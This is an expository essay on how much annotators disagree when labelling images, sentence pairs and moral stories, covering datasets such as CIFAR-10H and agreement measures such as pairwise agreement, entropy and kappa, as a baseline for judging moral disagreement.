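# Disagreement over image and language labels as a baseline for moral disagreement

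## What is being compared, and why

When several people sort the same pictures, sentences or situations into categories, their answers often differ. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, the things they label are called items, and the differences are called annotator disagreement. Computer scientists collect these labels in very large numbers because machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and the collections now cover moral questions as well as pictures of animals. Moral questions have a reputation for dividing people. How well deserved that reputation is depends on how much people disagree about items with no moral content, and on what causes the disagreement in each case.

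### A deer, a loom and a closed door

The first item is a colour photograph of a deer, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a computer icon. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected labels for 10,000 pictures of this size from people online, with about fifty people judging each one. Each person clicked one of ten words surrounding the picture (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost every word got votes for this deer, and that the annotators as a group failed to recover "deer". People agreed far more about a frog from the same collection, which two annotators labelled a horse or a deer and the rest labelled a frog.

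The second item is a pair of sentences, "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing". In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 annotators per pair whether the second sentence was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the first. For this pair, 35 answered definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither, a nearly even split. For another pair, all 100 agreed that if a man running a marathon talks to his friend, a man is running.

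The third item is a story from the internet forum Reddit, in a section where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. A salesperson in an insurance company's uniform knocked, carrying flyers. The writer, who already had insurance, said "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor could speak, and closed the door. A friend thought this was rude. Readers vote in the comments for one of five verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. All seven readers who voted on this story put the other party in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 such stories with their votes. A moral verdict is a label of this sort, which marks an act as wrong or identifies who is in the wrong.

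So the moral item is the only one of the three on which everybody agreed. Three items are weak evidence. Hechinger and colleagues picked the deer to illustrate disagreement, and the loom pair comes from a set that Nie and colleagues restricted to pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Seven votes are also few. If 80 percent of the forum's readers took the writer's side, seven readers voting independently would all take that side about one time in five. Lourie and colleagues also found that some situations in the same collection were clear-cut and others divisive. Still, the three items show that the type of question does not by itself determine the amount of disagreement.

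### How a labelled dataset comes about

A labelling dataset starts with a list of categories and a collection of items, which annotators then sort into those categories. Peterson and colleagues hired 2,571 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each was paid $1.50 to sort 200 pictures, which took 15 minutes on average. To catch people who were clicking carelessly, the researchers included an obvious picture every twenty trials, and they dropped the 14 participants who scored below 75 percent on these. Nie and colleagues were stricter. Their annotators had to get five easy items right before starting, then go through a training round, and after that about one item in ten was a hidden test.

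The test items were ones on which more than 95 percent of an earlier group had agreed. Excluding people who disagreed with the majority on hard items would create agreement by selection, leaving no disagreement to study.

Annotators also have to choose a label, and Nie and colleagues told theirs to pick the best category even if they felt uncertain. In one of their pairs, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement to judge is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators called the statement "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither". We can't tell from these counts how many of the hundred were sure of their answer and how many were guessing.

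Most datasets do not keep counts of how many people chose each label. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) note in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that most supply one label per item, typically a majority vote. This is called the gold label, and users of the dataset treat it as correct. For instance, when seven people label a photographed face "surprise" and three label it "fear", Singh and Pakrashi train their models on "surprise" alone.

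Voting is useful because people make mistakes. If each annotator errs one time in ten on a question with two possible answers, and the errors are independent, the majority of three annotators will be wrong less than three times in a hundred. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts voting where people largely agree, and gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of such a question. But Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite image-labelling research in which annotators differed even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

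When annotators disagree, taking a vote discards much of the information about how their answers were divided. The label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label, keeps that information. For the marathon pair, 100 percent chose "definitely correct". For the loom pair, 35 percent chose "definitely correct", 34 percent "definitely incorrect" and 31 percent "neither". A vote gives both pairs the gold label "definitely correct", although the loom pair's label would have been "definitely incorrect" if one annotator had switched from the first to the second. A small panel can also produce a gold label that few people in a larger panel would choose. Three of five people judged it "definitely correct" that a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, which set the gold label. When Nie and colleagues asked 100 people, 93 chose "neither".

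A gold label also discards the second most common answer. Peterson and colleagues regard human errors as informative about the structure of the visual world, since mistaking a dog for a cat is more sensible than mistaking it for a truck. A gold label of "dog" records neither error. Gold labels also hide who was outvoted. Fleisig and colleagues point to evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, and Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, add that on complex tasks the real experts may be in the minority. The people outvoted on a blurred image of a deer mostly saw some other animal, whereas those outvoted on a moral question may have a different moral outlook, and the gold label leaves out that outlook.

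### The three baselines

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including deer. Paid students made the original labels by going through search results for each class and rejecting pictures that did not belong. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty new labels for each of the 10,000 test pictures.

ImageNet is a large repository of photographs, which its creators used Mechanical Turk to label, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that this puts synonyms in the same category and separates the different senses of a word. The competition that grew out of ImageNet uses 1,000 of the categories, including 118 breeds of dog.

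The task in the loom example, natural-language inference (NLI), is to judge whether a second sentence is true, false or undecided given a first. Researchers call these three answers entailment, contradiction and neutral. In two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, each item set aside for testing has five labels, and the majority label is the gold label.

Dataset creators sometimes remove a disagreement before annotation begins by stipulation, which means adopting a rule about how a word will be used. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes its ten classes as "completely mutually exclusive", which is true of automobiles and trucks because neither class includes pickup trucks. A larger scheme puts mushrooms under fruit and vegetables, and Krizhevsky acknowledges the mismatch: "Yes, I know mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables". Such rules do no harm when sorting photographs, but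 it is much less clear that they could settle a moral disagreement.

### Why a baseline

To judge whether people disagree unusually often about morality, we need to know how often they disagree about other things, such as which animal a picture shows or whether one sentence implies another. Suppose, to invent some figures, that on average 75 percent of annotators choose the most popular verdict on a moral story. If the average is 98 percent for small pictures and 97 percent for sentence pairs, morality looks like a special case. But if it is also 75 percent for sentence pairs, much of what looked like moral disagreement might be ordinary disagreement about what a text implies.

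That second possibility deserves attention because moral items are often presented as text. Before judging the closed door, a reader has to fill in what the story leaves unsaid, for example that nobody had asked the salesperson to visit. Two readers with the same moral principles can fill such gaps differently.

Fleisig and colleagues reject the assumption that people disagree only on subjective tasks. NLI is one of their counterexamples, and the loom pair supports them. Sorting tasks in advance, as Singh and Pakrashi do when they treat naming objects as objective and reading emotions as subjective, is therefore no substitute for measuring disagreement. The two groups of tasks may still differ, though, because two tasks can both produce disagreement for different reasons.

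Any gap between two disagreement figures will partly reflect how the items were picked. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes answers vary. With sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects, people err so seldom that fifty responses would reveal little. The choice of forum stories probably raises disagreement too, because they come from people who already wondered whether they had done wrong.

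The comparison also bears on a dispute over whether AI systems will learn human values from many examples, much as they learn perceptual concepts such as faces. The view that they will is easier to defend if human judges disagree about moral items about as much as they disagree about pictures, and for similar reasons.

### Difference in degree, difference in kind

Moral disagreement differs only in degree from disagreement over image and language labels if the same causes produce both, in different amounts. People may misread an item, such as a blurred picture of a deer. The item may leave something out, or the category may be vague, as "sewing" is when the picture shows a woman at a loom. The remedies for these problems (a sharper picture, more context, a better definition) would then work on moral items too.

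Moral disagreement differs in kind from disagreement over image and language labels if a substantial part of it has a source that the other disagreement lacks. In that case, two annotators would know the same facts, understand the words the same way, reconsider, and still give opposite verdicts. Both would think that a rule about how to use the word "wrong" didn't address their disagreement.

Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views involved cannot all hold. "Variation" seems right for the loom pair, since a person who counts weaving as sewing and a person who does not may only be using a word differently. It fits moral verdicts less well, because a reader who blames only the writer and a reader who blames only the salesperson seem to be contradicting each other, and both would probably say so.

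The amount of disagreement alone cannot show why people disagree. A 60–40 split over a picture may have different causes from a 60–40 split over a story, and a story may divide people twice as much as any picture for the same mundane reasons. Experiments that keep the item fixed and change the question are more informative. Fleisig and colleagues describe one in which annotators did the same task in two forms, such as judging whether an outfit matches a description or whether it violates a dress code containing that description. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constitute one. Applying a rule evidently involves something besides perception, perhaps concern for the person who would be penalized. But this example concerns a dress code rather than morality, and a shift in the typical answer does not establish a deeper division among annotators.

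The comparison therefore has to go in this order:

1. Pick a measure of agreement that gives comparable figures for ten picture classes, three inference labels and five verdicts.
2. Read the three baselines with it: simple pictures, fine-grained picture categories and sentence pairs.
3. Measure moral labels on the same scale.
4. Sort the causes. A mistake is a label that its own annotator would withdraw on a second look or on learning a relevant fact; ambiguity lies in an item or category that lets more than one label be reasonable; in a settled difference of view, each annotator gives the same answer again and stands by it.
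5. Judge whether the moral labels contain more of what the baselines contain, or something that the baselines lack.

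## Choosing a measure that works across tasks

The simplest measures of disagreement count how often annotators give an item the same label. Others also correct for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers designed this correction to check whether a dataset is reliable, and it suits that purpose, but it makes figures from different tasks hard to compare.

### Measuring one item

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two annotators drawn at random give an item the same label. Suppose *n* people label an item, and n₁ of them choose the first class, n₂ the second, and so on. Dividing the pairs who agree by all the pairs there are gives

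A = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

A is 0.33 for the loom pair, whose votes split 35, 34 and 31, and 1 for the marathon pair. For a very large panel, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + …, where p₁ is the fraction of annotators who chose the first class.

Majority share is the largest of those fractions, 0.35 for the loom pair. Entropy measures how spread out the whole label distribution is:

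H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes divide evenly. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the loom pair scores 1.097 nats out of a possible 1.099 for three labels. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, which makes the score about 44 percent higher for the same level of disagreement.

The three measures can rank items differently. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of readers of one forum story blame the writer and 40 percent blame the other party. On a second story, 60 percent blame the writer and the rest split evenly among the four remaining verdicts. Majority share is 0.60 for both stories, but pairwise agreement is 0.52 for the first and 0.40 for the second, and entropy is 0.67 nats for the first and 1.23 for the second. Entropy is a poor guide to polarization, since the story with two opposed camps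 gets the lower score. It is more useful for finding items on which many labels seem possible. Pairwise agreement is the easiest to interpret, and its average over items summarizes a whole dataset.

### Correcting for luck

Two annotators who never looked at the items would still agree sometimes. If each answered "not wrong" nine times in ten at random, they would agree on 82 percent of items. Chance-corrected measures subtract agreement of this sort:

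κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, averaged over items, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if annotators chose labels at random with the frequencies they actually used. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The measures in this family differ mainly in how they compute Aₑ. Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. It multiplies the first annotator's frequency for each class by the second's, then adds up the products, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, provided every item has the same number of labels. It pools everyone's labels and adds up the squares of each class's overall frequency.

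Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the expected disagreement. For unordered classes in a large dataset, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, recommends alpha for its flexibility, because it can handle missing labels and count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. But someone must decide how far apart two labels are. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour such weighted measures for many language tasks but concede that their values are even harder to interpret. There is no obvious way to compare the distance from "cat" to "dog" with the distance from "nobody is in the wrong" to "everybody is".

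James also describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, which is only roughly right. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) notes that Cohen's kappa allows the two annotators to use labels at different overall rates, whereas Fleiss' kappa and alpha do not. The difference could matter for moral labels, where some judges are harsher than others. Suppose one annotator calls 70 percent of stories wrong, another calls 30 percent wrong, and they agree on 60 percent of stories, the maximum possible at those rates. Cohen's kappa is 0.31. With pooled rates it falls to 0.20, because pooling counts the whole difference in severity as disagreement.

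### One split, three kappas

In each of three invented datasets, annotators split 90 to 10 on every item. The first dataset has two classes, each the majority choice on half the items. The second has ten classes, all used equally often. The third has two classes, but the majority chooses the same one on every item.

| Dataset | Pairwise agreement | Majority share | Entropy (nats) | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
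| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes, favoured equally often | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Ten classes, equally used | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Two classes, every item leaning the same way | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.82 | 0 |

Annotators disagree equally often in all three datasets, yet kappa ranges from 0 to 0.80. Journals typically expect a kappa of at least 0.6, according to Wong and colleagues, so only the first two datasets would meet that threshold.

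The kappa of zero is correct. In the third dataset, the labels don't distinguish one item from another, and annotators who chose the popular word nine times in ten without looking would have produced the same counts. Kappa measures how well labels distinguish items, which anyone who wants to train a model on those labels needs to know, but it doesn't measure how often people disagree about an item.

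Other corrections have similar problems. An older coefficient, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, assumes that all classes are equally likely. It raises the third dataset's score to 0.64, the same as the first's, but leaves the ten-class dataset at 0.80. Dividing entropy by its maximum also makes disagreement in the ten-class dataset look too low, at 0.14 against 0.47 for the two-class datasets.

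Pairwise agreement and majority share are the measures to compare across tasks. Entropy also works if the datasets use the same logarithm base and panel size. Kappa and alpha can be safely compared only between datasets with similar numbers of classes and similar class frequencies.

Wong and colleagues would disagree with part of this, since they list percentage agreement among the "ad hoc, misguided quality metrics" that have displaced chance-corrected ones. Their complaint is fair as a point about quality control, because annotators who marked every story "not wrong" would agree perfectly and tell us nothing. Raw agreement is also hard to compare across tasks. People answering at random would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a tenth of the time with ten equally used classes, so an agreement of 0.82 is further above chance in the second case. The sensible course is to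 report the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance as separate figures.

Their own remedy is to have every group label the same items. They had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label the same videos of facial expressions, about four million judgements in all. They then computed a version of kappa between annotators in two different cities and divided it by the geometric mean of the kappas within each city. A ratio near 1 means that people in two cities differ no more than people in the same city do. This works well for comparing groups of people, but it can't compare labelling a photograph of a deer with judging a story about a salesperson, because the two tasks can't use the same items.

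### Panels of three or five

Datasets also differ in how many people judge each item, which affects some measures. Suppose a population is split evenly between two labels for an item, and three people judge it. All three agree a quarter of the time, giving a majority share of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, giving 2/3. The average is 0.75, although the population's majority share is 0.50. The average is too high because majority share counts whichever label got the most votes, and in a small panel one label often gets ahead by chance.

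Pairwise agreement does not have this problem. When all three people agree, every pair matches, and when they split two to one, one pair in three does. The average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 0.50, which is correct. This holds only if the formula counts pairs of different annotators. Squaring each label's share and adding the results gives 0.67 for a panel of three, because it also pairs each annotator with themselves.

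For the evenly divided item, the average majority share falls to 0.69 with five annotators, 0.66 with seven and 0.56 with fifty. Comparing fifty labels per picture with five per sentence pair, or with a handful of votes per story, would therefore overstate agreement on the text. Entropy also makes agreement look too high when there are few annotators. With three, it averages 0.48 nats, while the true value is 0.69.

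With real data the error can be large. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the majority share fell short of 1 by an average of 0.26 when computed directly and 0.39 under one standard correction. Three or four votes per text are too few to tell which figure is closer to the true value.

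For two-class tasks, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators for lopsided items, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for nearly even ones. They put the bias at under 0.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 test pictures, with the ten classes reduced to two and about fifty labels per picture. The bias would be largest for divisive moral items with few votes.

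Researchers can make majority shares comparable by drawing the same number of labels at random for each item in every dataset before computing them. The result no longer estimates the population's majority, but it consistently measures how large the majority is in a random panel of a fixed size, such as three or five. Pairwise agreement doesn't need this step, though with only three votes per item, it is reliable only as an average over many items.

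### The ceiling on accuracy

Unlike the other measures, the majority share, averaged over items, gives the highest accuracy that any single-label predictor can reach when each answer is scored against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. If annotators split 90 to 10 on an item, the best a predictor can do is give the majority label, which will be right 90 percent of the time. The same limit applies to human experts.

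Researchers often mistakenly treat agreement between annotators as the ceiling instead. In the 90–10 case, two annotators agree 82 percent of the time, but a program that always gives the popular answer agrees with them 90 percent of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulation. They created two artificial annotators with identical tendencies but independent random variation, trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators had an average kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had about 0.35 with them because it had averaged out their random variation. The model could fall below the annotators' agreement when they relied heavily on information withheld from it.

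The ceiling also depends on who labels, under what conditions, and what counts as correct. If the majority vote is the answer key, a program can in principle score 100 percent even on items that sharply divide people. Ushio and colleagues describe a case where labeling conditions differed, and the error floor computed from CIFAR-10H labels was higher than the 0.05 percent error a model had already achieved on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The model had not beaten a mathematical limit, because the original labels reflected information that the CIFAR-10H annotators didn't have. Those labels came from searches for each class made before the pictures were shrunk, while the annotators saw only the shrunken versions.

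### Your own view, or our rule

Changing the instructions can affect agreement more than most differences between tasks do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply someone else's rule. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each post hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, got the same question as the second and a short definition, but no guidelines.

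| Group | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group shows that asking about "criteria" does not by itself increase agreement. The guidelines increased it, presumably by deciding borderline cases in advance so that everyone could look up the same answer. Nothing in the result suggests that the second group had come to share a view of hatefulness. Whoever wrote the guidelines had already decided where to draw the line, which moved any dispute about it to the drafting stage. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

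The same table shows why expected agreement should be reported alongside raw agreement. The own-view group's raw agreement of 73.9 percent is not far above the 67 percent or so expected by chance, a figure calculated from its kappa of 0.20. Chance agreement is this high because roughly four in five of the group's labels were the same.

A moral dataset with detailed labeling instructions could easily show more agreement than a picture or sentence dataset without them, simply because of those instructions. Only descriptive labels give direct evidence of how much people's moral views differ.

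### Format, and what agreement leaves open

The form of the question can also change which items people disagree about, even when overall agreement barely changes. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer-science students judge pairs of chatbot replies to 720 prompts. Each student rated the replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, said which of the two was better. Two students preferred the same reply 54 percent of the time when the preference came from their ratings and 59 percent when they chose directly. But the prompts with sharp disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual students preferred the same reply in both formats just 60 percent of the time.

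Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items. The data support a weaker claim, because with only two annotators per item, sharp disagreement is partly due to chance. Some of the mismatch would probably also appear if people repeated the same format. Still, it would be rash to call a moral story "contested" based on one way of asking about it.

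Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labelling is a form of measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument, and should then check whether the results are repeatable and correct. Agreement between annotators is evidence only of repeatability. If annotators all take "wrong" to mean "illegal", they will agree, but their labels will measure judgments about legality instead of morality.

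One researcher who was interviewed had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team enlarged the unit of text from the sentence to the whole exchange to raise agreement. As a result, a remark repeated three times within an exchange counted only once, even though repetition may be what sways a jury.

### What has to match

Before setting one agreement figure against another, it is worth checking the following.

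- Selection of items. Nie and colleagues' pairs had already divided a smaller panel, so they overstate disagreement about sentences in general.
- Number and overlap of classes. Merging two classes can never lower pairwise agreement, and splitting one can never raise it. Where classes overlap, as "rude" and "wrong" might, people who see an item the same way can still label it differently.
- Forced choice. Annotators who must answer may guess. Those who can choose "needs more information", as the forum's readers can, may gather on that option or divide over whether to use it.
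- Time allowed. James cites evidence that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons, and that long sessions without breaks make answers more variable.
- Screening of annotators. Strict screening can create agreement by selection, and so can recruiting a uniform group of experts.
- Instructions, including whether they ask for a view or supply a rule, and how much of the item annotators get to see.

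Few pairs of datasets match in every respect, but a mismatch does less harm when we know which way it biases the comparison. The moral items might, for example, be drawn from contested cases while the pictures are not. If people still disagreed no more about the moral items than about the pictures, the mismatch would strengthen the case that moral disagreement is ordinary in size. If they disagreed more about the moral items, the selection alone might explain the difference.

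## Simple image categories: CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H should be the easiest baseline to interpret. Its ten classes are familiar and do not overlap, and every picture has enough labels to show how people's answers vary. Disagreement here is unlikely to come from different values or different ideas of what a class such as "frog" means.

### The experiment

After a practice round, each person saw 20 pictures from each class, and Peterson and colleagues shuffled the positions of the ten words for each participant. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) explain in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, a psychological study of the same data, that the software enlarged each picture to 160 by 160 pixels, so the pictures looked blurred rather than tiny.

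The 2,557 people who passed the attention checks made 200 judgements each, which gives the published total of 511,400. Each picture got 47 to 63 labels, with an average of 51.

Two features of the task probably raised disagreement. There was no "can't tell" option, so a person who saw only a brown smudge had to guess. People were also told to be quick as well as accurate and were paid a fixed fee, so faster workers earned more per hour. On average, people spent about four and a half seconds on each picture.

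### How much people disagreed

Singh and Pakrashi report that all annotators chose the same word for 35.7 percent of the pictures. In a panel this large, even occasional mistakes can prevent unanimity on most pictures. If each annotator picked a wrong word 2 percent of the time, at random, 51 annotators would all agree on only 36 percent of pictures, while 10 annotators would all agree on 82 percent.

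Entropy is a better measure of how mild the disagreement was. Singh and Pakrashi report a mean of 0.075 on a scale where 1 is an even split over all ten classes. That is 0.17 nats, compared with 1.10 for the loom pair. Most pictures with any dissent fall well below this average. Battleday and colleagues found that the entropies roughly follow a power law, with many pictures near zero and a long tail of contested ones. Peterson and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the pictures account for most of the uncertainty.

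Average majority share and average pairwise agreement are the two measures best suited to comparing tasks. The unanimity and entropy figures together put majority share between about 90 and 97 percent and pairwise agreement between about 88 and 95 percent. The low ends would require nearly a fifth of the pictures to split people exactly in half and each remaining disputed picture to have a single dissenter. The high ends would require dissenters to spread evenly over the nine other classes. The real data look like neither extreme, so 95 percent for majority share and 92 percent for pairwise agreement are reasonable estimates. The agreement expected by chance is about 10 percent, because the ten classes are equally common.

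The majority vote rarely differed from the gold labels, which Krizhevsky's student labellers had assigned separately. Hechinger and colleagues report that each class has 1,000 pictures by the original labels and between 981 and 1,015 by majority vote. The totals could be similar even if many pictures had swapped classes, but *CROWDLAB* (2022), a paper on combining labels from several annotators, also found the majority vote highly accurate when it used all fifty or so labels. An annotator's chance of choosing the gold label should therefore be only slightly below the average majority share.

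People disagree more about facial expressions. Singh and Pakrashi ran the same analysis on FER+, a collection of small greyscale photographs of faces that people sorted into eight expressions. Mean entropy was about 0.51 nats, three times as high as for CIFAR-10H. Annotators were unanimous on 28.0 percent of the faces, compared with 35.7 percent of the CIFAR-10H images, but each face had at most ten votes, and unanimity is easier to reach with fewer votes.

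### Which classes people confused

Battleday and colleagues found that people most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. Deer and cats were the most disputed classes in Singh and Pakrashi's analysis. Hechinger and colleagues modelled the votes statistically and found a clear separation between the animals and the vehicles.

The same pattern appears in neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify from examples. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* describes networks that first trained on other kinds of object, in some cases without labels, and then learned the ten classes from a few examples of each. Their errors resembled the human ones, which suggests that the confusions come mainly from how the animals and vehicles look, and much less from how people use the words.

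### Blur, slips and meanings

An annotator may choose a dissenting label because the picture does not show enough detail, because they hurried or clicked the wrong word, or because they understand the category differently.

Slips can explain only part of the disagreement. If they are equally likely on every picture, their rate cannot be much above 2 in 100, since a higher rate would have left fewer than 35.7 percent of the pictures unanimous. Such slips alone would produce a mean entropy of at most about 0.10 nats, well below 0.17. If roughly 5 labels in 100 differ from the majority, as the working estimate implies, more than half of those differences must come from something about particular pictures.

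The CIFAR-10H images are ambiguous mostly because they are blurry. Hechinger and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the images' size and quality, and Battleday and colleagues liken low resolution to removing information and adding perceptual noise. The blur is also deliberate, meant to make answers vary.

However, the information was sometimes in the picture. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight networks on CIFAR-10's gold labels and found 5,044 pictures on which all eight gave the same answer but the human annotators disagreed. The networks were wrong on 8 of them, so the pixels held enough information to identify nearly all of these objects, at least for a program already trained on 50,000 pictures from the same collection. People glancing at a blurred image for a few seconds could not always identify the object, or did not take the trouble.

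Differences over what the labels mean probably contributed least to the disagreement. A person who calls a deer a horse is wrong about the animal, and would very likely admit the mistake on seeing the sharp original. The boundary between automobiles and trucks is more open to argument, but Krizhevsky had removed the obvious borderline case by leaving out pickup trucks. The collection still contains some pictures near the edge of a category, which Peterson and colleagues considered a strength. Researchers cannot distinguish these from pictures that are merely hard to see using the votes alone. They would have to show people the same pictures again, or sharper versions.

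### The same ten classes with less care

A second set of labels, CIFAR-10N, shows how much the procedure matters. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. They paid three cents for ten pictures and gave large bonuses to workers who did more batches than average. They did not check answers against the gold labels, and rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. They wanted the labels to contain realistic errors.

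| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels per picture | about 51 | 3 |
| Basic pay per picture | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Pictures with unanimous labels | 35.7% | 60.3% |
| Pairwise agreement | 88–95% (calculated) | 60–74% (calculated) |

Unanimity is higher in CIFAR-10N only because three people are more likely to all agree than fifty-one. Any three annotators from CIFAR-10H would have agreed on more than 80 percent of pictures, compared with 60 percent in CIFAR-10N. Individual labels in CIFAR-10N differed from the gold label about 18 percent of the time, and the majority vote differed 9 percent of the time.

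Most of these extra errors look like carelessness. If three workers had erred independently at the observed rates, at least one would have been wrong on 44 percent of the pictures. The actual figure was 40 percent, so the errors were spread widely rather than concentrated on a few hard pictures. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that every network it trained on these labels, using methods designed to tolerate errors, was more accurate than the workers who supplied them. This is consistent with random errors, because training averages them out.

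Wei and colleagues also found that the workers were more likely to answer "horse" than "deer" and "automobile" than "truck", though the classes were equally common. Someone unsure what a picture shows may choose the more familiar word.

Pay, checks and incentives all changed together, so we can't tell which lowered agreement the most. But the classes and resolution stayed the same, and both sets of pictures come from the same collection. Pairwise agreement can therefore differ by at least 14 percentage points without any change in the subject matter.

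Screening out annotators for low accuracy can also remove real disagreement. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) returned to 886 of the most disputed CIFAR-10H pictures. Its researchers did not exclude anyone for low accuracy alone, because measuring accuracy treats the CIFAR-10 labels as the truth and they wanted to keep the full variety of what people saw.

### Training on the disagreement

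Peterson and colleagues collected the labels to test whether human disagreement could improve image classifiers. They trained two versions of eight neural network designs, one on each picture's gold label and the other on its label distribution. The distribution for an unclear picture of a cat might be 70 percent cat and 25 percent dog.

Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on other CIFAR-10 pictures. The gain was larger on unfamiliar pictures. In the most distant test, which used photographs of related animals and objects (gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses), accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. These results are from 2019, and the accuracies were low even for that time because each network was trained on only 9,000 pictures instead of the usual 50,000.

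Confidence changed more than accuracy. Cross-entropy, a penalty that is heaviest when a network gives the correct answer very little probability, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant test. Networks trained on the distributions were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Some of this benefit might come from any training that discourages certainty, even if the labels don't reflect human doubt. To test this, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on 50,000 pictures and trained them further on several kinds of label. The human distributions for individual pictures were best for predicting how people would divide over new pictures. Giving every picture of a cat the same average distribution worked less well, so the differences between individual pictures mattered. The advantage of human labels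 was less clear for predicting the gold label, where an artificial method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels had lower cross-entropy in most of the networks.

Later work found an even more limited gain. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) turned the task into ten yes-or-no questions, such as "cat or not?", and trained simple models on either the majority vote or all the individual labels. The two methods differed little on the full set, as expected, since most label distributions are nearly identical to the gold label. Using all the labels gave better results on a harder subset of 441 pictures, where at most 90 percent of annotators agreed.

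Networks trained only on gold labels do not pick up human doubts. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks were unanimous on 78 percent of the pictures that divided people, and each network's uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement (rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match). Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, found a closer connection when they looked only at networks' errors. They scored each picture by taking 1, subtracting the share of people who chose the gold label, and adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. A picture that 80 percent call a deer and 15 percent a horse scores 0.35, and a tie scores 1. The pictures that leading classifiers got wrong scored much higher than pictures picked at random.

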